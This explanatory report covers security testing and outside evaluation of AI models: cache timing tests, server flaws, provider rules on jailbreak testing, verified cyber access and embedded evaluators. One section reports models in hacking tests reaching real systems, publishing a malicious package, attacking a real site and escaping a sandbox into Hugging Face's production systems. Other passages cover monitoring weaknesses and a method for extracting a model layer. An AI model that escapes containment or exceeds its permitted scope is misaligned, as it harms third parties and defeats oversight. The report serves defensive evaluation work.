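Many servers keep a prompt cache, which stores intermediate results for text they have processed. When a new request starts with the same text, the server reuses those results and the first token of the reply arrives sooner. If customers share a cache, one customer could guess the opening of another's prompt, send it, and learn from the faster response that the guess was right.

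A tester can check for sharing with two accounts of their own, so that nobody else's data is involved:

1. The first account sends a long, random, harmless text.
2. The first account sends it again. A faster reply shows that the service uses a cache.
3. The second account sends the same text, and then a new random text of the same length.
4. The tester repeats this with fresh texts and compares the second account's times for the two kinds of request.

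If the second account gets faster replies to texts that only the first account had sent before, the two accounts share a cache. The number of repetitions depends on how noisy the times are. With a false-alarm rate of 5% and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ / δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the response times and δ is the time saved by the cache. If both are 150 milliseconds, 16 requests in each group are enough. If σ is still 150 milliseconds but the cache saves only 30, each group needs about 390.

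In 2025, Chenchen Gu and colleagues at Stanford University reported detecting caches shared between customers at seven API providers, including OpenAI. Providers can change their caching at any time, so the finding may not apply to their current services. A test that finds no sharing between two accounts is also weak evidence that caches are separate if the accounts' requests went to different servers.

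Safety checks can distort timing measurements. OpenAI may delay a reply while it runs additional checks on a suspicious user, and Claude's fallback adds the time of the declined attempt to the wait for the first token. Timing tests should therefore use harmless text and an account that has not been sending attacks.

### Testing model files and servers on site

An organisation that hosts its own model can inspect all of this software, and nobody else will do it for them. The work starts before the model runs, with the weight files. Some use pickle, a Python format that stores both data and instructions for rebuilding it. Loading the file carries out those instructions, so a malicious file can run code on the machine. The safetensors format avoids this by storing only the numbers and a description of their layout. A downloaded model with an unusual design may also come with its own Python code,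 which the loading software runs if the user permits it.

The organisation should list the file types, scan the files without loading them, and load them for the first time on a machine with no network connection or credentials. These steps check whether the files are safe to load. Checking the weights for backdoors requires a separate scan, because either problem can occur without the other.

Safer settings can fail too. In versions up to 2.5.1 of PyTorch, the software that loads many models, a malicious file could run code even in the loading mode meant to prevent it. This flaw is CVE-2025-32434 in the public CVE list, which gives each known flaw a number and names the affected versions.

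Inference servers have similar flaws. CVE-2025-32444 describes an optional component of vLLM that accepted pickle data over the network without checking who had sent it. If an organisation had switched the component on, anyone who could reach its network port could run code on the server. CVE-2025-46570 describes a timing difference caused by prompt caching in vLLM versions before 0.9.0, which matters when several departments or clients share a server.

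A tester should compare the exact versions in use with these records and check whether the affected component is active. A scanner that reads only version numbers will report some flaws that do not apply and miss any that nobody has recorded.

The advice to pin the server version so that test results stay valid conflicts with the need for security updates, because a pinned server keeps its known flaws. The organisation has to install important fixes and then repeat at least a sample of the attack prompts, since new server software can change the model's replies.

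Vulnerability records do not cover configuration mistakes. The most serious is an inference server that answers anyone who can reach it. They can use its computing time, and requests sent straight to it bypass filters built into the application. The tester should look for open ports from outside the organisation and from an ordinary machine inside it. Every port, including those for administration, monitoring and communication between machines, should refuse requests without credentials.

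### Who is responsible for each layer

| Layer | Hosted model | Self-hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Application, tools and credentials | Customer tests | Organisation tests |
| Safeguard filters | Provider maintains its own; customer checks the settings and measures their effect | Organisation chooses, installs and tests |
| Model files | Provider tests | Organisation scans before loading |
| Inference server | Provider tests and updates; customer can measure a few effects | Organisation tests and updates |
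| Network access | Provider protects the server; customer protects its application and API keys | Organisation protects everything |

When a third party hosts the model, the customer relies on the host for the running service but should still scan any weights it downloads. With a sealed server on the customer's site, the vendor is responsible for the inference software, but the customer still controls the surrounding network and can limit what a compromised server could reach.

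The customer is responsible for the first row in every arrangement. OpenAI tells customers with approved access to its hacking-capable models that the approval does not configure their tools or limit what an agent may touch. It advises them to review sensitive tool calls before they run, and to block the action whenever the review is unavailable.

By default, Azure lets requests continue when its content filter fails. An organisation that hosts its own model can check whether its system does the same by switching off the filter and sending a harmless request. An Azure customer cannot cause an outage, but can feed its application a copy of the response Azure sends when the filter has not run, and check whether the application shows the unfiltered text to the user.

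## Permission, data handling and isolation during tests

Many of the tests described so far would break a provider's rules if a customer ran them on a hosted model without permission. An organisation that hosts its own model needs much less permission, but it has to isolate its tests from other people's systems without a provider's help.

### What a customer may test without asking

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards" without defining either. "Unsolicited safety testing" could mean testing OpenAI's models or using them to test someone else's system. The ban on circumventing safeguards clearly covers jailbreaks. The policies allow model evaluation and benchmarking, but only in a passage about training other models, and that passage doesn't lift the other prohibitions. A customer can therefore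 measure how accurately a model summarises contracts, but needs OpenAI's approval to try to jailbreak it. OpenAI grants such approval case by case, for a named partner and use.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires customers to get prior authorisation before bypassing Claude's guardrails by instructing the model to produce harmful outputs, for example through jailbreaking or prompt injection. Under this wording, even a plain list of harmful questions may require permission. The policy separately allows security research on systems the customer owns or operates.

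The email assistant falls somewhere between these two clauses, because the customer owns the application and Anthropic owns the model inside it. Injecting an instruction to write malware is a request for harmful output, but injecting one to add a harmless marker word to a summary probably isn't. A customer who wants certainty should get written authorisation that specifies the attacks, accounts and dates.

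As of December 2024, Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI banned attempts to get around safety filters but allowed Google to make exceptions for educational or scientific purposes.

AWS, Microsoft and Google let customers run penetration tests on their own cloud resources without prior approval. AWS restricts this to listed services, Microsoft forbids denial-of-service tests, and Google requires that tests affect only the customer's own projects. These rules cover a scan of a rented machine that runs the email assistant or a self-hosted model. They don't authorise jailbreak attempts on Claude through Amazon Bedrock, because Anthropic's policy also applies to customers who reach Claude through cloud providers and resellers.

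Before running a published set of attack prompts, a tester should remove any related to child sexual abuse material, unless the provider and the organisation's lawyers have agreed to them. OpenAI and Anthropic both report such material to the authorities, and Anthropic also reports activity that facilitates its production.

The rules also restrict what a customer can do with the results. OpenAI forbids customers from using its models' outputs, including scores and labels, to train a model meant as a substitute for its own. For example, an organisation might use an OpenAI model to judge attacks on its self-hosted assistant. Publishing the scores in a test report is evaluation, but training the assistant on them to refuse more attacks could break the rule.

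### How providers respond to attack traffic

A provider that sees thousands of attack prompts can't easily tell a tester from an attacker. Anthropic may issue a warning, or slow down, limit, suspend or close the account. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes a mix of automated systems and human review behind these decisions. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* lists attempts to circumvent safeguards among the prohibited uses, and OpenAI can revoke access to its services. A few refusals during normal work are less serious. Under Anthropic's policy, a block does not by itself indicate a violation.

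The bigger risk for a business is that a suspension also takes its product offline. Running the tests from a separate account limits the damage, but only if the provider knows about the account, since Anthropic forbids using several accounts to avoid detection or get around a ban. The two-account test for shared caches uses harmless text and doesn't try to evade anything, so it seems compatible with this rule, though telling the provider beforehand is still sensible.

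Since October 2026, Anthropic has let platforms that serve many clients label each request with the client it belongs to, so that a restriction can apply to one client instead of the platform's whole organisation. Platforms can also look up which of their clients Anthropic has restricted or banned.

Since September 24, 2026, Anthropic has charged for some refusals that occur before any output, including those in its biology category but not those in its cyber category. At Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million input tokens, 10,000 refused biology prompts of 500 tokens each cost $40.

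### Verified access for security work

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that checks users' identities, on February 5, 2026. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that the request "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from an owner who wants to patch a program or from someone who wants to break into it. If the model refuses everyone, defenders lose a useful tool. Knowing who is asking gives the provider some evidence of the purpose, though a verified user can still lie.

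Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes a wider rollout of the programme in April, after some partners found that earlier models refused questions with both defensive and offensive uses. By June OpenAI had a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. It scored 85.6% on a test of reproducing known software flaws, compared with 81.8% for the ordinary GPT-5.5, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). This small gap suggests that verified users benefit more from fewer refusals than from a more capable model. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that refusals were still a common complaint in August, when OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber.

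OpenAI's programme now goes by the name Daybreak. Anthropic's equivalent is the Cyber Verification Program, which it expanded to three tiers on October 6.

| Tier | Who can apply | Typical work | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Sorting vulnerability reports, malware analysis, checking patches | GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards |
| Daybreak Red | Businesses | Advanced authorised security assessments | GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |
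| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Excludes penetration testing |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Up to 75 users |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure | Up to 25 users; Anthropic reviews applications with the US government |

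All of these tiers cover using a model as a tool against other software. A company's approved red team can ask Claude to write an exploit for the company's own web server, but it may not jailbreak Claude. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* changes only the cyber safeguards, so the biology filters work as before, and the usage policy still applies in every tier. OpenAI also keeps its usage policies in force and limits Daybreak to systems the user owns or has explicit permission to test.

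Anthropic aims to answer Defense applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, though Red Team applications were taking longer in October because of high demand. A testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access if it has a recent credit for a flaw on the public CVE list or a recognised testing accreditation. A smaller firm with neither needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent example of its work.

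Anthropic's approval covers an organisation's own systems by default, so consultants working for clients need a separate approval for each service. If a company relies on outside testers, the testing firm has to apply. OpenAI also limits Daybreak to internal use and directs firms that serve outside customers to a partner programme.

On most products, an approved tester may still get standard refusals until an administrator switches the access on. OpenAI's setting must also be included in each request, so safeguards can vary within a test run if a program omits it from some requests. Anthropic's Red Team Access requires the customer to turn off API keys, so a testing tool that logs in with a key needs another method, such as short-lived credentials from the company's identity system.

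Approved users can also lose access. In August 2026, users on OpenAI's forum reported in *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account* that they had lost Daybreak Blue without warning. In a notice on the thread, someone who appeared to be OpenAI staff blamed a technical issue that affected a limited set of users and asked them to verify again. Several then failed the new check, and at least one could no longer start it after three attempts. Another user wrote that support staff had confirmed the technical fault but could not restore the earlier approval. These problems are self-reported, and the thread doesn't show how many people lost access or got it back.

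OpenAI announced stricter conditions in July. Mitchell (2026) reported in *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for cyber access* that individual members without a hardware-backed passkey would return to default access after September 1. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. A test with a fixed deadline therefore needs an alternative, such as an open-weight model that can do the same work.

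### Legal protection for good-faith testers

A provider's approval protects only the people it has approved. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI developers make two broader commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would promise not to sue researchers who test its models in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also protect their accounts from suspension, for example by letting universities vet researchers on its behalf. Longpre and colleagues considered developers' own access programmes a poor substitute, partly because those programmes are not independent of the companies' interests.

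Attackers can call themselves researchers and send the same prompts as real ones. Vetting testers reduces this risk, but it takes time and favours people who belong to an institution. A developer could instead judge them afterwards by whether they reported their findings and avoided harm. This would let more people take part, but the developer would have to leave suspicious accounts open until it could judge them.

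Existing law gives testers only partial protection. In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, but a company can still sue testers or close their accounts. The policy concerns security flaws, so it is unclear whether it covers tests for biased or abusive answers.

Some of the industry has moved towards the proposal. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounty schemes that pay people for reporting flaws, published a safe-harbour statement for AI research. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing of their own AI systems as authorised and not to take legal action over it. OpenAI's usage policies contain no such general promise, but they offer approval for particular partners and an appeal against mistaken enforcement. Testers can seek individual authorisation from Anthropic or look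 at the terms of its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. Contracts that give outside evaluators deeper access can include their own protections.

### What the provider keeps

A tester's requests may contain working attacks, the application's real system prompt and clients' documents. Anthropic's *API and data retention* sets a 30-day retention period for Claude Fable 5.2, with no zero-retention option unless Anthropic expressly authorises it. According to *Covered Models*, Anthropic's list of the models under this rule, Anthropic then automatically deletes the data unless it is part of a safety investigation or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

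An organisation that otherwise has zero retention can accept 30-day retention for a single workspace, according to Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace*. It could run its Fable 5.2 tests there with invented documents and leave its other workspaces unchanged. Invented data is enough for most tests, since a made-up password reveals a leak as well as a real one would.

Zero retention protects testers less than it protects other customers, because attack prompts are more likely than ordinary ones to be flagged by Anthropic's safety systems. Anthropic may keep the inputs and outputs of a flagged conversation for up to two years, even under zero retention. It also keeps the results of its safety classifiers.

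Some features store data even when the organisation has zero retention. Batch requests stay stored for 29 days, and uploaded files stay stored until they expire or the customer deletes them. The API doesn't block these features, so a tester who moves 20,000 prompts to the batch service to save money loses zero retention for those prompts without seeing an error.

The 30-day retention rule dates from June 2026, when Anthropic released Fable 5. In *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, Willing (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted to detect misuse that shows up only across many requests and accounts. Banks, law firms and healthcare providers objected that they could not let an outside company store such data. In September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps the monitoring data in cloud storage the customer controls. In the meantime,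 it let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 with zero retention. The article's headline overstates the change, because the default for Fable 5.2, released in November, is still 30 days.

OpenAI has announced a similar system, Private Safety Processing, which monitors for misuse without keeping prompts and replies. Approval for Daybreak does not include zero retention by default. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program also requires retention, except for organisations that already have an exemption and use the access internally.

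Data-handling rules differ again on cloud platforms. In mid-2026, AWS's *Data retention* required Bedrock customers to allow data sharing with the model's provider to use certain models. Anthropic's newer documentation says that retained data on Bedrock stays in the cloud provider's environment. Because these sources differ, a customer should check the settings and terms for its own account before sending anything confidential.

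### Licences, authorisation and logs on local hardware

With a self-hosted model, no provider watches the traffic or suspends the account, but the model's licence still applies. Many open-weight models, including Qwen3 and DeepSeek's recent releases, use the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, neither of which restricts testing. Since Llama 3.2, Meta's use policy for its Llama models has prohibited users from intentionally circumventing or removing safety measures. Read literally, this could cover fine-tuning that removes refusals from a private copy, though it is unclear whether Meta would object to an internal security test. The organisation should save the licence with the weights, because terms can differ between versions.

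Testers who own the hardware still need permission to test the systems connected to it. If an agent can reach the payroll system, both that system's owner and the team that runs the model have to agree to the test. A commentary in SC Media, a security publication, lists what a normal penetration-testing agreement covers: the targets, the excluded systems, the credentials, the conditions for stopping, what happens if testers find production data, and how long they keep the evidence. The same list works for an internal test. On rented machines, the provider's rules also apply.

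Local testing lets the organisation keep full logs, including the raw prompt, the random seed and any reasoning the model wrote. It also keeps sensitive test data in-house, as long as the attacker model and the judge also run locally. But the logs are themselves a security risk, because they show which attacks work and contain whatever the attacks extracted. They need encryption, access limited to a few people and a deletion date.

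### When tests reached real systems

In 2026, several tests of models' hacking ability affected systems outside the test environment. SC Media reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three cases in which models had reached real systems. In one, a model solved a challenge by publishing a malicious package to a public software registry, and real machines downloaded and ran it. Two of the affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything.

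Another case involved an OpenAI model and Irregular, a company that runs such tests. The model's instructions said it had no internet access, but the environment was connected. The test's fictional target also shared its name with a real domain, and the model attacked the real site. Irregular later traced its customers' disclosures to a single fault in one test scenario.

Three cases in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000, but that average is a poor guide to the risk of a particular test. If the fault is in the environment, it exposes every run in that environment and none elsewhere.

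The intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, began when OpenAI's models escaped an isolated internal test. They got out through a previously unknown flaw in a package proxy, a server that fetches software from a public registry, and then reached Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions, and the activity involved four accounts at four outside services.

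SC Media's account is second-hand, but OpenAI has confirmed its outline. OpenAI (2026) announced the Hugging Face incident on July 21 and said it happened during a model evaluation. On August 4, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had found model activity beyond the intended boundaries. OpenAI also said that some of these evaluations deliberately lower the model's safeguards to measure its underlying ability. Network controls matter more when the model is less likely to refuse a harmful action. An organisation that removes the refusals from its own copy of a model takes the same risk.

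These failures suggest several precautions for anyone who tests an agent:

- Block all outgoing connections, then try to reach an outside address from inside the environment. Telling the model that it has no internet access does not disconnect it.
- Give fictional targets names that end in ".test" or ".invalid". Internet standards reserve these endings, so no real site can have such a name.
- Copy the necessary software into the environment before the run and remove any connection to a public registry. The agent then cannot publish a package, and there is no proxy for it to attack.
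- Record network traffic on a machine the agent can't reach, and stop the run at the first unexpected connection.

Petri's simulated tools avoid most of this risk, but an invented server can't show whether an exploit works.

### What a test should leave on record

Anthropic could count its three cases because it still had records of the earlier runs. SC Media's commentary argues that every evaluation should produce a dated record, so that if someone finds a fault months later, the tester can tell which runs it affected. The first six rows of the table follow the commentary's list, and the last row covers the changes in models and servers described earlier.

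| Record | Question it can answer later |
|---|---|
| Version of the testing software and environment | Did this run use the faulty version? |
| Network rules actually in force | Could the model have reached the internet? |
| List of targets and their addresses | Did a target name lead to a real system? |
| Model, safeguards and verified-access setting | Did the test run with the protections both sides had agreed? |
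| Whether other customers shared the environment | Could a fault in someone else's test have affected this one? |
| Date and location of the stored evidence | Where are the full logs? |
| Hosted: model named in each response. Self-hosted: hashes of the weights and server version | Do the results apply to the model now in use? |

The record of network rules should come from the running system, because the written plan may be wrong. In the Irregular case, a record of the plan would have shown an isolated environment.

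An organisation that pays for a test depends on the testing firm's records. SC Media's commentary recommends two contract terms. One would require the firm to tell the customer about any serious fault in an environment that the customer's runs used, even if the fault was found during another customer's test. The other would give the customer the right to ask which of its past runs the fault affected.

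A firm can honour those terms only if its records still exist when someone finds the fault. The run record does not need to include prompts or replies, so the firm can keep it for years and delete the sensitive logs much sooner. After the logs are deleted, the record can still show that a run used a faulty environment, but not what the model did there.

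## Deeper access to models whose weights stay with the developer

The owner of a closed model can let outside evaluators see much more than customers do without giving them the weights. Charnock and colleagues call this structured access, in which the evaluator works through a controlled interface that allows extra tests but limits misuse. An evaluator can get extra permissions on the API, have white-box analyses run on the developer's servers, use sealed hardware that protects both sides' secrets, or work in the developer's offices. Fine-tuning has recovered abilities that prompting did not reveal. As developers remove it from their public APIs, evaluators need special permission for tests that any customer could once run.

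### Extra permissions on the API

The simplest arrangement keeps the ordinary API but changes what it accepts and returns. According to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, OpenAI supplied the finished GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, presumably without the usual guardrails, for a test in June. METR could also read the model's raw reasoning and received OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about risks.

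Turning off a hosted model's filters lets the evaluator see how the model responds to attempts that a filter would have blocked. A version without refusal training helps the evaluator tell whether the model can't do something or only refuses to. If that version tries to write a working exploit and fails, the ordinary model's refusals were probably not hiding that ability.

Developers can also grant grey-box access, for example by letting evaluators see log-probabilities, fine-tune the model on their own data, or see how the filter classified each message. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic have given the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, several versions of their safety classifiers, along with classifier scores and documented weaknesses.

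Each permission creates a risk of leaks or misuse. A dishonest evaluator could carry out a cyberattack with a model that does not refuse requests. Log-probabilities can reveal the model's hidden width, and a list of successful bypasses would be valuable to attackers. An evaluator who works for several developers may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Developers can limit these risks with accounts that expire, logs of what the evaluator did and non-disclosure agreements.

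Confidentiality also affects what the public learns. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams before publishing its post about GPT-5.6 Sol.

### White-box analysis on the developer's servers

A developer can also run the evaluator's analysis on its own servers. The evaluator sends a program, such as one that trains a probe to recognise prompt injections, and gets back the result of running it on the model. The same arrangement could in principle support gradient searches, steering and fine-tuning with the evaluator's own training objective, without releasing the weights.

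How much this reveals depends on what the server sends back. Carlini and colleagues recovered a model's final matrix W from its score lists, but only up to an unknown change of coordinates. An evaluator who could also read the hidden state g would know both z and g in the equation z = W g. The evaluator could collect h prompts with linearly independent hidden states, put the states side by side in a matrix G and the score lists in a matrix Z, and calculate

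W = Z G⁻¹

That would copy one layer of the model, apart from rounding errors. Charnock and colleagues warn that access to activations and gradients could expose other parameters.

The server can reduce the risk by returning less data. In a model with a width of 8,192, the activations at one layer for 1,000 emails of 500 tokens each come to about 4.1 billion numbers. If the server trains the probe and returns only its score for each email, the evaluator gets 1,000 numbers. But the evaluator then has fewer ways to spot a mistake in the analysis and must trust that the developer ran the program on the right model.

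In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluators had piloted white-box access to a closed model. Their survey relied on public information, so it could have missed a confidential trial.

### Secure enclaves

Evaluators also have secrets to protect, chiefly their test questions, because a developer that saw them could train its model to answer them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne's *Position* (2025) calls the need to protect both sides' secrets the mutual privacy problem, and considers cryptographic and hardware-based solutions.

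The main hardware solution is a secure enclave, which relies on the same kind of shielded memory and attestation as the sealed servers that vendors install on customers' sites. A test could work like this:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a program and on what it may output.
2. The hardware proves to both of them that it is running that program.
3. The developer loads the encrypted weights, and the evaluator loads the encrypted questions.
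4. The program puts the questions to the model and releases only the agreed output, such as an overall score.

The enclave protects the inputs but not secrets that the output reveals. If the agreed output includes full score lists, the evaluator can still work out the model's hidden width. If it is a single score, the evaluator cannot tell whether the model failed a question because it lacked the knowledge or because the question was badly worded.

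A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic alternative that lets someone prove a calculation was correct without revealing the data that went into it. A developer could use one to show that a published score came from a particular model.

Neither tool is ready for routine use on the largest models. Charnock and colleagues expect that both will have to handle large computations more efficiently and take less work to operate. Enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time.

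### Three access levels and the EU Code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires the companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but does not specify what that means in practice. The Code recognises three standards for appropriate access, and Charnock and colleagues propose an access level for each.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Black-box, with raw reasoning, earlier checkpoints, versions without refusal training and the option to turn filters off | Adds fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, log-probabilities, control of sampling and filter verdicts | Adds activations, gradients, custom training objectives and full access to the filters |
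| Information | System prompt, sensitive topics in the training data, how the filters work and perform, brief statements about internal tests | Adds tool configurations, sampling settings and detailed descriptions of internal test methods | Adds a detailed breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
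| Might suit | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the results |
| Standard in the Code | "Best practice" | "The state of the art" | "More innovative" |

AL1 counts as black-box access, but it lets testers turn off all the filters and query a version of the model without refusal training, which customers cannot do through the API.

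Charnock and colleagues matched the levels to the Code based on their reading of it. They acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation and that following best practice or the state of the art does not guarantee compliance. They derive part of AL1 by analogy with the Code's rules for monitoring after a model's release, which require signatories to give outside evaluators the version with the fewest safety measures, together with its reasoning. They argue that the same access before release would carry similar risks and costs, so evaluators should get it then too. A developer could object that an unreleased model is more sensitive.

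AL2 is called the state of the art, but it combines permissions that different evaluators and researchers received on separate occasions, and any one evaluator may not have had all of them. Charnock and colleagues still consider it clearly feasible, because contracts and controlled APIs can handle most of the security risk.

The Code treats at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators had a week for Claude Sonnet 4. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, had less than a week. With so little time, evaluators can run tests they already have but can rarely design new ones or repeat those that fail.

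Deeper access can make up for some of the time lost in a shorter test. To estimate a 2% chance of a harmful opening by sampling, with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points, an evaluator needs 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.002², or 4,900 replies. If the model answers without reasoning first, the evaluator can use log-probabilities instead of sampling any replies. During a longer, four-week test, the developer may also change the model, so the results may not describe the version it releases.

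Brundage and colleagues propose a separate scale of four AI Assurance Levels, which rate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. The lowest, AAL-1, represents the best of current practice. AAL-2 relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the company more broadly. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels are not yet feasible. An evaluator that cannot examine internal decisions or interview staff could offer little assurance about the company, even with AL3 access to its model.

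### Evaluators inside the developer's offices

Some evidence, such as source code, records of training runs and what the staff know, is available only inside the company. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. CNA reports that AI companies worry such people could take proprietary information to rivals.

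OpenAI had already tried a smaller arrangement. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents. The researchers could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, but only under escort and on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. They found several weaknesses in the monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but neither group had verified this.

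OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions, so readers could not tell whether a topic was missing because the researchers had not examined it or because OpenAI had removed it. METR and Redwood said they expected more openness in future evaluations.

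Time can limit on-site work even when access is good. Mother Jones reports that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face intrusion spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

### Anthropic's agreements with Accenture and METR

On September 18, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluation partner. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will red-team models, assess their alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. Anthropic said embedded evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, but acknowledged that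 nobody had yet set standards for what they should see or how they should report it.

Accenture's independence is open to question. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly and that the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

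METR's arrangement with Anthropic, announced on October 15, avoids this conflict because METR takes no money from AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Six METR employees received office space, company hardware and broadly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* says METR can publish its assessments without prior approval.

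Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, including customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that if METR considers the redactions excessive, it can say so publicly without revealing what they cover. To limit leaks to Anthropic, METR staff who work with the company on other projects cannot see the team's work.

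### OpenAI's November agreements

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements on November 16 with METR, Apollo, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab that studies the behaviour of AI models) and Goodfire (a company that analyses models' internals).

| Evaluator | Task | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records |
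| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | Review the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; selected tests, transcripts and models, with raw reasoning |
| Goodfire | Monitor training runs and look for faults | Model internals, through Goodfire's own analysis platform |

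Goodfire's work gives outside researchers close to white-box access to a closed model, but the findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns, though according to the AI newsletter thezvi, the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

Evaluators give the most detailed accounts of access terms. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, which OpenAI may grant or decline, and will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals.

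Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the agreement prevents it from publishing results about such models. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees OpenAI on behalf of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee.

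Apollo will publish two reports. Under its terms, which thezvi quotes, OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but cannot request them merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to describe the limits of its own work "meta-transparency" and an essential part of the agreement.

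A stricter rule covers conversations with staff. Suppose an employee tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from the monitoring records. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data just because it is unfavourable. It also selects the employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names.

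### The dispute over employee-like access

Critics compare these terms with the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that the assessors' scopes are very narrow and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None can read Slack, where staff discuss their work. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly.

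OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list and can seek official statements about things they learn informally. In the announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI calls the access deep because assessors can get some of the same resources as its researchers, including source code, model checkpoints and monitoring systems. It also says the programme supports its commitments under the White House accord, which calls for independent assessments of safety controls.

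The critics are right that this is not employee-like access. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. The lack of standards may explain why the terms differ between evaluators, but Anthropic had agreed to give METR broader access a month earlier. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assessment is narrower than the survey of misaligned behaviour METR had proposed.

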